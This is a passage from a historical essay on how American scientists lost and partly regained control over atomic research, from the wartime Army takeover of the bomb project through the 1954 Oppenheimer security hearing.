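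Civilian direction had limits because the armed forces still decided what to buy. Bush had promised to supplement their research, not replace it. OSRD signed radar contracts worth about $157 million, while the services bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment.

### How the bomb went to the Army

The armed forces at first lost influence over uranium research. When the NDRC absorbed Briggs's committee in 1940, Bush dropped its Army and Navy members, added five scientists, and paid for the work from his own budget. The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether uranium would matter in the war, so they asked an independent group of physicists. The group recommended a "strongly intensified effort", but spending stayed at a few hundred thousand dollars.

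On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to begin production without permission. He also let Bush explore construction needs with the Army. A committee under Arthur Compton, a physicist and Karl's brother, then estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush forwarded its findings in late November. Roosevelt returned them on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advice to keep them in Bush's safe. By then the United States had been at war for six weeks, and Bush had put an engineer in charge of planning the plants.

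By the spring of 1942 five methods of making material for a bomb looked about equally promising. The scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five because nobody wanted to lose months finding out which was best. Bush and Conant sent the proposal to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army handle the construction. Roosevelt approved a full production programme in June. He approved the project again in December, although Bush warned him that no schedule could guarantee beating Germany. The Department of Energy concludes that no single decision created the American bomb project.

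The dates help to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the war. Spending remained small for two years after Einstein's letter. Roosevelt then sped up the research eight weeks before Pearl Harbor, which suggests that the MAUD report made a difference. He approved the factories only once the country was fighting. Wellerstein regards this approval as the decisive step, because several powers had research programmes but only the United States went on to full production. British scientists had written the most persuasive warning, but their government didn't build a bomb during the war. Turning a persuasive warning into a bomb also required a rich country's resources, and probably a war.

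Bush wanted to hand the project over to the Army. Even the low estimate of the cost of separating uranium was more than OSRD's whole budget for 1941–42, and OSRD normally left large-scale production to the armed forces. The Army could obtain scarce building materials, hide a huge sum in its accounts and guard the work. In March 1942 Roosevelt accepted the plan to involve the Army on the condition of "absolute secrecy", as Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

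The bomb differed from radar in its demand for secrecy, the cost of its plants, and the need to build them while the research was still going on. These features would favour the Army even if nobody had been trying to take the bomb away from scientists. Military usefulness doesn't explain the project's transfer to the Army. Radar was at least as useful in 1942, and OSRD spent far more on it, but the main radar laboratory stayed at MIT under civilian direction until the end of the war. Construction alone is also a weak explanation, because the Army hired private companies to build and run its plants, and OSRD might have hired the same ones if it had received the money.

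Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the Army's project, the Manhattan Engineer District, in September 1942. OSRD transferred its research contracts to him on 1 May 1943. The civilian phase was small, according to Department of Energy figures.

| Body in charge | Years | Money for the bomb | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC | 1940–41 | $0.5 million | Bush, with Briggs's committee |
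| OSRD | 1941–43 | $14.6 million | Bush and Conant |
| Army | from 1942 | $2.2 billion | Groves, under a committee that Bush chaired |

Gross and Sampat give a somewhat higher figure of $19 million for the civilian phase. By either figure, civilian agencies handled less than one percent of the bomb project's money. The Army spent about four times as much on the bomb as OSRD spent on all its research.

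Bush and Conant remained among the project's top policymakers. From late 1941, a Top Policy Group set broad policy. Its members were Roosevelt, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. A year later, a Military Policy Committee began to supervise Groves. Bush chaired it with Conant as his alternate, and its other members were General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell. The Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush* compares this committee to a company's board of directors, with Groves as the vice president in charge of operations.

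The Army therefore only partly took over the project. A general ran the work and spent the money, but he reported to a committee with a civilian chairman. Neither Bush nor Conant was a nuclear physicist, however, and nobody behind the 1939 letter sat on either body.

### What happened to the people who gave the first warning

When Bush reorganized the Uranium Committee in 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from membership in deference to the Army and Navy, even though neither service still had a seat on it. This excluded the refugees Szilard, Teller and Wigner from policy, though they could still do research. Szilard worked in the Chicago laboratory that produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, but he could no longer sit down with Briggs and tell him what the government should buy, as he could in 1939. Army intelligence refused Einstein a clearance in 1940. In 1942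 Groves drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but Stimson declined to send it.

Physicists had begun the secrecy themselves in 1940, when they took the lead in keeping papers on uranium out of journals that Germans could read. Officials soon saw that they could use secrecy to control people as well as information. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions. Bush overruled it, arguing that a scientist of doubtful loyalty was safer inside the project, under oath and observation. If the bomb came close to practical results, he wrote, it would be well to "put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country".

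Under Groves, security officers applied a rule called compartmentalization, which allowed people to know only what their own jobs required. The Army chose an isolated site at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the laboratory that would design the bomb, partly because it thought universities were too hard to control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, negotiated a compromise in 1943 that let scientists there talk more freely than Groves wanted. Elsewhere, a physicist might know a great deal about uranium and nothing about the schedule, the targets or the intelligence on Germany, and he could not legally take his worries to a newspaper or his congressman. Roosevelt helped shut down union organizing at the Berkeley laboratory, which removed another way for employees to act together.

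The Danish physicist and Nobel laureate Niels Bohr avoided most of these obstacles but did no better than the other scientists. He had reached the United States after fleeing the Nazis. By 1944 he was convinced that secrecy would lead to an arms race, and that the Allies should tell the world about the bomb to prepare for international control. He met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, but in September 1944 the two leaders rejected his proposal in writing. Roosevelt came away mostly worried that Bohr might alert the Soviets. Bohr's failure suggests that the other scientists would have needed more than access to leaders to win their case.

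### When Germany turned out to have no bomb

Late in 1944 the original reason for the project disappeared. That November, Allied investigators on a mission code-named Alsos, which followed the armies into Europe, found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. According to Atomic Archive's summary of their findings, Germany's effort had foundered by mid-1942 and never progressed beyond laboratory work. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an Army officer how wonderful it was that the Americans would not have to use their own bomb. The officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

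The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying after the war that had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger". If fear of a German bomb had also been the government's only reason for the project, the news from Strasbourg should at least have led officials to discuss stopping. Nobody in authority seems to have raised the question. On 30 December 1944 Groves gave Roosevelt a report predicting a bomb by early August 1945.

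The project's aim had already changed. Roosevelt and Bush discussed using the bomb against Japan as early as June 1943, when they still feared that Germany was ahead. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that, after "mature consideration", they might use it against the Japanese. Groves remembered Roosevelt asking that December whether a bomb could be ready to use against Germany, though neither Groves's notes from the time nor Stimson's diary mentions it. Wellerstein infers from this fragmentary evidence that Roosevelt first thought of the bomb as a deterrent and gradually came to see it as a weapon to use.

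Institutional momentum may have contributed to the decision to continue, but the country was also still at war with Japan, which was reason enough to finish the bomb. By then the Army had built enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State, and officials expected to account for the money. Szilard recalled that when he met James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, in May 1945, Byrnes asked how the government would get Congress to fund more atomic research if it had nothing to show for what it had spent. Szilard had no reason to flatter Byrnes in this account. The evidence is not enough to tell how the project would have ended if both Germany and Japan had surrendered in 1944.

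At least one scientist did leave when the German threat disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. In a 1985 essay he recalled hearing Groves say, at a dinner in March 1944, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to go home once he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets. The official explanation for his departure was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his true reasons, so he could not use his departure to persuade anyone else.

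Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He thought that some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. The largest group, in his view, had no scruples about the work and left others to decide how to use the results.

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory had finished much of their work by 1945 and had more time to think about what came next. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined on the condition that he could give his views to a senior official if the Americans got the bomb first. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven that he chaired, including Szilard, completed the Franck Report. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of observers from many nations.

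Franck carried the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. The government had already asked other scientists for advice. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a group of Stimson's advisers that included Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Conant had suggested that the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. On 16 June Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

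Szilard then circulated a petition to President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April. In the final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Teller declined to sign. He wrote to Szilard that he did not think it was his place to object, and that using the bomb in combat might even help by convincing people that the next war would be fatal. The cause worth fighting for, he wrote, was an end to secrecy.

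Arthur Compton passed the petition up the chain of command to Groves, who kept it until 1 August. The order to bomb Japan had gone out on 25 July. Truman was still on his way home from the Potsdam conference in Germany when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, and historians have found no sign that he had seen the petition by then. He depended on his advisers more than Roosevelt had, because Roosevelt had never told him about the project.

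The petition would probably have changed little even if Groves had not delayed it. Stimson and Truman could have answered it with the advice of four of the project's most eminent scientists. A poll of 150 scientists at Chicago that July was also inconclusive. Only 15 percent chose using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46 percent chose a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a warning shot or the destruction of a city. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had the access that Szilard lacked, but when he argued in late June for warning Japan a few days in advance, his advice had no more effect than the petition.

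Secrecy and exclusion kept the Chicago scientists from reaching the public and from influencing the decision early. They do not fully explain why the scientists lost the argument, because the officials who heard similar arguments in person also rejected them. Franck and Szilard also did not ask the Army to stop making bombs. If they had won, the United States might have used the bomb differently or not at all, but it would still have had the bomb.

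### Who paid, who decided and who knew

The five questions about money, control, secrecy, products and prohibitions have different answers for OSRD and for the bomb.

Taxpayers paid for both, but most members of Congress did not know that Congress was funding an atomic bomb. Wellerstein points out that in one respect the project's leaders feared Congress more than they feared German spies, because Congress could stop the work and the Germans probably could not. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican congressman, threatened to strike down the project's budget unless someone explained it to him. He had heard that Conant and others had sold Roosevelt a scheme for breaking down the atom. Stimson refused to explain, and Engel eventually gave in.

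In OSRD, civilian scientists chose the projects and Bush could end them. Groves made the daily decisions on the bomb, while Roosevelt, Stimson, Bush and a few others set policy. The policy group was small even by wartime standards. When Bush asked whether to bring in the secretary of the Navy, Roosevelt said, "No, I guess not, not now." The scientists the government listened to at the end were mostly those who had built its institutions or run its laboratories.

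OSRD kept secrets too, and its divisions shared only what they needed to. But its researchers helped make products that thousands of soldiers had to use, and its medical committee circulated progress reports among its contractors. By contrast, even the existence of the bomb project was secret. The government took ownership of its contractors' atomic patents and put most of the patent applications under secrecy orders.

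OSRD's work produced radar, rockets, shells that exploded when they came near their targets, and better ways to make or use medicines. It also laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. The Army built the factories and the weapons. Bush, Conant and Tolman watched the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

Almost every prohibition applied to people outside the project or to scientists who wanted to talk about it. American officials tried to monopolize the world's uranium ore, which would deny it to rivals without limiting the United States. The closest thing to a restraint was the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. The Americans asked for consent in the summer of 1945. The British readily agreed to using the bomb on Japan, but they hesitated over an American plan to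 publish a history of how the two countries had made it.

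## Did scientists recover control of atomic energy and research funding after 1945?

In September 1944, almost ten months before the first test, Bush and Conant began to worry about the bomb's future and asked for limits on a weapon that their own government would soon possess. None of the three earlier warnings had included such a request.

### The memoranda of September 1944

On 22 September Roosevelt called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that the only others present were Admiral William Leahy and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser. Bush came away suspecting, with good reason, that Roosevelt wanted to keep the bomb in American and British hands after the war and use it to control the peace. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* reports that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed a few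 days earlier to continue their secret partnership in peacetime, and that Roosevelt had shown the agreement to none of his advisers. On 25 September Bush told Stimson that the president had thought the matter "only part way through", a remark he repeated in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944).

Stimson urged Bush and Conant to put their view on paper, and they sent it to him on 30 September. They argued that the American lead was temporary, since the Soviet Union could have a bomb within three or four years. A hydrogen bomb, which would fuse light atoms and might be a thousand times as powerful, could follow. If the Americans and British tried to keep the secret, the Soviets would work in secret too, and the two sides would end up in an arms race. Bush and Conant therefore proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organization, whose inspectors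 could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, quotes their hope that this would remove "some of the dangers to civilization".

Bush and Conant's forecast was fairly good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, five years after their memorandum, whereas Groves had expected it to need twenty. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) cites two historians who think Bush and Conant wrote mainly to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that a monopoly could last. Bush and Conant's argument was unusual among security arguments because it named both civilization and the United States as referent objects, and they thought the same policy would protect both.

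In October Bush looked for a way to raise the subject without mentioning the bomb. He suggested to Conant that biologists from every country meet regularly to share what they knew about epidemics, which would probably expose any large secret germ warfare programme. He called this an "entering wedge". Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, thinks the idea relied too much on scientists being open with one another: "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism." A government could run a hidden programme or send scientists who were willing to lie. His objection applies less to the September memorandum, which provided for inspectors.

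Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded that memorandum to Roosevelt. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) recalled describing the choice between secrecy and international control to Roosevelt in March 1945, four weeks before the president died. Bush and Conant also hid their fears from the scientists at Los Alamos. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found no sign that anyone there, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, raised moral or strategic doubts about a hydrogen bomb during the war. Oppenheimer and Fermi both recommended pursuing it in peacetime.

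Conant wanted both restraint and more weapons. In May 1945 he told Bush that the government should give first priority to research on the "super-duper", presumably the hydrogen bomb, and equal priority to an international arms commission. Byrnes similarly wanted to build as fast as possible while trying to improve relations with Moscow, and the Interim Committee's members generally agreed. The Army could carry out the weapons work on its own, but an arms commission and better relations with Moscow required Stalin's cooperation.

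### Who would own the atom at home?

Bush and Conant opposed lasting secrecy toward other countries, but they supported a domestic law that would have preserved much secrecy. On 19 July, three days after the first test, they met Groves and the lawyers working on a bill, according to the notes of the Interim Committee (1945). The War Department's allies in Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced the bill in October. It would have given a commission of military and civilian members sweeping powers over atomic research. According to the American Physical Society (APS), people who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison.

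Truman asked Congress to pass the bill quickly. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, though Atomic Archive notes that Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected. They had worked under Groves's security officers for years and did not want to do so in peacetime. They also thought that nobody could control atomic energy completely without controlling much of ordinary physics. TIME's *International Heads Up* quotes a statement in which a Chicago group argued that the greatest secret had been "the fact that it was possible" to make a bomb, and that Hiroshima had given that away.

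The petitioners of July 1945 could not reach the public, but by October their successors were famous and could talk to newspapers and lobby congressmen. TIME's *The Guilty Men* describes scientists rushing from their laboratories into politics, and a House committee that began rewriting the May-Johnson bill after many protests. Opponents in Congress then had the hearings moved to a new Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who sympathized with them, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge.

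Groves thought McMahon's bill was too weak on security. His case was helped in February 1946, when news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the civilian commission, the Nuclear Museum reports, and the senators accepted a version of it. They also made the secrecy rules much stricter. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for complete civilian control, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

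The Act moved the Army's laboratories and factories to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five full-time civilians appointed by the president. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had managed a public electricity and dam-building agency in Tennessee. Scientists advised the AEC through a General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which included Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi. The armed forces had a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the two disagreed, the armed forces could appeal to the president. The director of the AEC's weapons division had to be a serving officer.

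Civilian control affected who held the bombs. In July 1948 Truman refused to let the armed forces take custody of them, and the AEC kept every complete weapon until 1951, when Truman transferred nine to the Air Force during the Korean War. But civilian control had very little effect on what the AEC built. Oppenheimer later testified that his advisory committee had concluded, without debate and with some melancholy, that the AEC's main job was to provide "atomic weapons and good atomic weapons and many atomic weapons". The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Los Alamos was a weapons laboratory, and therefore a security institution, under civilian control as it had been under the military.

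Secrecy also continued after the Army lost control. The Act created a category of "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using it to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anybody thought of it, without an official having to classify it. The FBI investigated everyone who needed access. A person who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty, so the scientists' victory led to a harsher maximum penalty than the ten-year sentences they had campaigned against. The Act even stopped the AEC from sharing industrial information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

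Scientists were on both sides of the fight. Bush and Conant, who had more power than any other scientists in the country, sided with the Army. The scientists who won had mostly been employees during the war. They won control over who ran the programme, the issue they had emphasized, but lost most of the argument about secrecy after a spy case drew Congress's attention.

### International control, from a common danger to a national advantage

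At Potsdam, Stimson had doubted that the United States could share anything with a police state. In September 1945 he changed his mind, and in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) he advised approaching Moscow about limiting the bomb. His successor, Robert Patterson, agreed in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and suggested that the talks might lead to a proposal to stop work on bombs.

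Bush preferred to proceed in stages, starting with scientists because they had the least to hide. According to the Department of Energy, he wanted all nations to open their research laboratories first, then exchange information on industrial uses under inspection, and finally promise to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The factories would keep running until then. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves assumed that the United States would keep making bomb material during the talks, partly because power stations might use it later.

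Military planners were more pessimistic. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, advised that no realistic inspection system was in sight. It warned that any country able to produce atomic power would be close to building a bomb, and concluded that the government should guard knowledge of civilian power as closely as knowledge of weapons. Bush and Conant had reasoned from the same physics that the knowledge should be shared with everyone.

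In January 1946 Byrnes asked Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson to lead a committee on the subject, with Bush, Conant, Groves and the lawyer John McCloy. Acheson wanted technical help, so he recruited a board of consultants under Lilienthal. Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains that the board's members came from business and engineering as well as science. But Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and supplied many of the ideas.

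The consultants thought inspectors could not police a world in which every country ran its own uranium mines and reactors. The inspectors would have to guess what each government intended, and governments would have strong reasons to mislead them. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, therefore proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safe work, such as medical research, but opening their own uranium mines would be a violation, whatever the purpose. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain little advantage over its rivals.

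The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was the closest the American government came to treating the bomb as a danger to everybody. The consultants accepted from the start that the American monopoly would end, probably within five to twenty years, as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows. But when Acheson's committee sent the plan to Byrnes, it added a letter about American security. In the letter, printed in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee warned that the plan required the United States to disclose information that other countries did not have. It also pointed out that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the international authority opened, only at some later stage.

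Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its ownership of mines. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Restricting the veto had a sensible purpose, since a permanent member could otherwise violate the treaty and block its own punishment. But the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted on almost every question, and the veto was its main protection in the United Nations.

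Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, countered with a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require every country to destroy its stock within three months. Governments would punish their own violators, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto. The United States was the only country with bombs to destroy, and it would have had to trust Soviet officials to report Soviet cheating. In July, while the delegates were still negotiating, the US Navy and Army exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on ships.

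Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before any inspections. By December the Polish delegate was objecting that adopting any report was useless until the great powers agreed on principles (United Nations, 1946). On 30 December the UN's atomic commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it could not work without Soviet consent.

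American officials had gradually gone from treating atomic energy as a shared danger to treating it as a national advantage. They did not have to reject international control outright, because they could accept it as a goal while adding conditions that protected the United States in the meantime. Bush himself had accepted continued production. In *Can We Have International Control of Atomic Energy?* (1950), Szilard complained that American delegates kept "playing their gramophone records" whenever the subject came up.

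A better American offer might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already told him much about the American bomb. He may never have intended to admit inspectors to a country where ordinary foreigners could hardly travel. Great-power rivalry, which Sears blames for such failures, could also have defeated a more generous plan. Turchetti finds an older cause in the wartime quarrels over what the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should tell one another about their research. In his view, these had made officials reluctant to share scientific information before the bomb became a diplomatic issue.

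### The Navy becomes a patron of science

Before 1940 American physicists had relied mainly on universities, companies and private foundations for funding. In July 1945 Bush proposed in *Science, the Endless Frontier* that taxpayers support basic research permanently. He wanted a single civilian foundation to fund the natural sciences, medicine, scholarships and long-range military research. Scientists and other private citizens would govern it and choose its director. He was trying to preserve OSRD's independence in peacetime.

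Kilgore, the senator who had questioned Bush about OSRD's contracts, thought public money should come with public control. His rival plan called for a director appointed by the president, a fair share of funds for every region, and government ownership of patents. Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design, but Truman vetoed it in August 1947 because it put public funds in the hands of people who did not answer to him. The two sides compromised only in 1950. The new National Science Foundation had a director appointed by the president and a board that was supposed to include scientists. It received $3.5 million for its first full year.

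Truman signed the law creating the Office of Naval Research on 1 August 1946, the same day as the Atomic Energy Act. Science for the People, a magazine by scientists critical of military research, quotes the office's mandate to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" because of its importance to naval power and "the preservation of national security". The argument that physics had helped win the last war was enough to make laboratory research part of defence, even without an emergency, and hardly anyone in Congress objected.

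By the late 1940s the government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the AEC, according to Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics*. The National Science Foundation's first full budget was less than 0.5 percent of that. The Korean War then permanently raised defence spending on research, which still made up about four-fifths of federal research and development in 1960. Physics Today's *Cold War Science* adds that the Defense Department paid for a third of all research and development in American industry during the 1950s.

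Physics depended on military funding more than any other field. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, cites the historian Paul Forman's figures that the military supplied 96 percent of funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Such counts usually treat the AEC as a military source, which suggests that historians do not regard it as fully civilian.

Forman argued in 1987 that military funding changed physics itself. The armed services supported some subjects more generously than others, and students went where the jobs and equipment were. Over time the discipline moved towards techniques and devices that the military could use, without officers having to order professors to study anything. Physicists still believed they were following their curiosity. Forman's main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Charles Townes, one of its founders,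 worked at Columbia University in a laboratory that the armed services funded. In 1958, while he was negotiating an Air Force contract, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organize a conference on technological uses of the new methods. The conference, held the next year, gave the field a name that placed it between physics and engineering.

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied that Forman was comparing postwar physics with an imaginary pure version. He argued that physics has no natural course for patrons to divert and has always consisted of what physicists chose to do with the support they could find. Physicists also helped to set the military's agenda, since the government relied on them for advice about which technologies to pursue. Some patrons gave them a lot of freedom. According to *Physics Today*, half of the Office of Naval Research's money went to nonmilitary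 research, most of it at universities. Not every agency wanted to run basic science. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that in 1947 the AEC's research director, James Fisk, warned it to support basic research only with great caution.

Kevles has the stronger argument about "distortion", because nobody can say what physicists would have studied in the 1950s without the Cold War. They might have had far less money for everything. But Forman can show that the patrons mattered without assuming a pure physics. An agency can let each professor choose his own problem and still shape a discipline by deciding which professors to fund. Physics Today cites a later study by Benjamin Wilson that traces nonlinear optics, a branch of physics, to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The historian Peter Galison wrote in *Physics between War and Peace* that no aspect of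 science funding remained unchanged after the war.

Scientists therefore regained a good deal of control over their daily work, and many of them had never been so well funded. They were less successful in getting that money from an institution of their own. Bush was partly to blame, because his insistence on a foundation free of presidential control helped delay it for five years. By the time it opened, universities depended on the Navy for funding. The foundation's first director, Alan Waterman, had himself been chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research.

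### The hydrogen bomb and the end of Oppenheimer's influence

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, turned the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", from a slow research project into an urgent political question. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia the year before and were about to win the civil war in China. Lewis Strauss, a banker and one of the AEC's five commissioners, claimed in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) to have started the debate with a memorandum to his colleagues. Teller and Lawrence were already campaigning for a crash programme.

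The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee what to do. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Oppenheimer, and all eight advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Conant drafted an annex for six of them, including Oppenheimer, which concluded that "a super bomb should never be produced". In *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer (1949) and his colleagues wrote that its dangers to humanity "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Once the problem of igniting it was solved, only the weight an aircraft could carry would limit its explosive power. The six also argued that the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if the Soviets built a super bomb, and that by holding back it might set an example and put some limit on total war.

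In a separate annex, Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world so and to invite other nations to promise not to develop it. Fermi reluctantly believed that the United States would have to build one if the Soviets did, whereas Conant and Oppenheimer were prepared not to build one even then.

This was a plea for restraint from the best-placed scientists in the government, but it was also a late change of mind. Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists reversed themselves at least once. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported work on it again by 1947. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. The committee still supported atomic weapons, and in the same report it advised the AEC to put more effort into small ones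 for battlefield use.

The AEC's commissioners split three to two against the Super, with Strauss among those in favour. The Joint Chiefs wanted it, and McMahon, a civilian legislator, wanted it as much as they did. He had taken atomic energy away from the Army three years earlier and now led the congressional committee that supervised the AEC. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a long letter to Truman, he wrote of a profound "atomic crisis" and attacked the arguments against a crash effort.

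On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the AEC would continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The debate had taken place almost entirely in secret, and many scientists complained that they could not discuss it openly. Civilian control had given opponents of the hydrogen bomb a formal hearing and a majority on two official bodies, but the decision belonged to Truman, who believed that the Soviets would build the weapon whatever he did.

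He was probably right about that. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The physicist Herbert York, who ran the second American weapons laboratory after Teller had lobbied for its creation, still thought the advisers had been right. He argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could have waited without much danger. It had a large lead in atomic bombs, and in 1952 it tested one with about thirty times the power of the Hiroshima weapon. If a Soviet test had proved that a hydrogen bomb was possible, the Americans could have caught up quickly. Restraint might therefore have been safe for the United States, but York's argument gives less reason to think that the Soviets would have joined in.

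American scientists tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable bomb three years later. By then Oppenheimer had lost his place in government. Late in 1953 William Borden, formerly the top staff member of McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, now chairman of the AEC, told Oppenheimer he could resign as a consultant or answer charges before a board. Oppenheimer chose the hearing, which began in April 1954.

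Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which the Army had known about when it cleared him. But one accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb. TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes the exchange in which the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, made him admit that the 1949 annex had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash version. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. Bush told the board that it should never have accepted a list of charges that could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions.

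The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had disturbed its members. On 29 June the AEC upheld the result by four votes to one. Its majority said that it was judging his character and associations, including lies he had told security officers in 1943, and not his advice on weapons. He had told those lies, so the hearing was more than a punishment for dissent, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have reopened the old file if he had supported the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the five commissioners, cast the one vote in his favor.

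Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired the day after the AEC revoked it. Conant and Rabi had also opposed the hydrogen bomb but kept their clearances, although Galison and Bernstein note that Conant's position may have kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences. In 2022 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's records, voided the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it.

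## When have states answered a security threat from technology with restraint?

On 25 November 1969, fifteen years after the Oppenheimer hearing, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stock and limit itself to defensive research. Scientists had again advised a president to give up a weapon of mass destruction, and this time the president agreed. Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. His officials reached the decision largely for reasons of national security, so treating a technology as a security issue does not always lead governments to build it.

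### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Scientists had also helped start the programme. During the Second World War, some of the government's leading scientific advisers saw disease as a potential new weapon, and unreliable intelligence about enemy programmes may have strengthened their case. By the 1960s, Army laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland were turning anthrax and other diseases into weapons, and trials over the Pacific suggested that aircraft could infect people across a very large area. As far as historians know, only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread germs on that scale.

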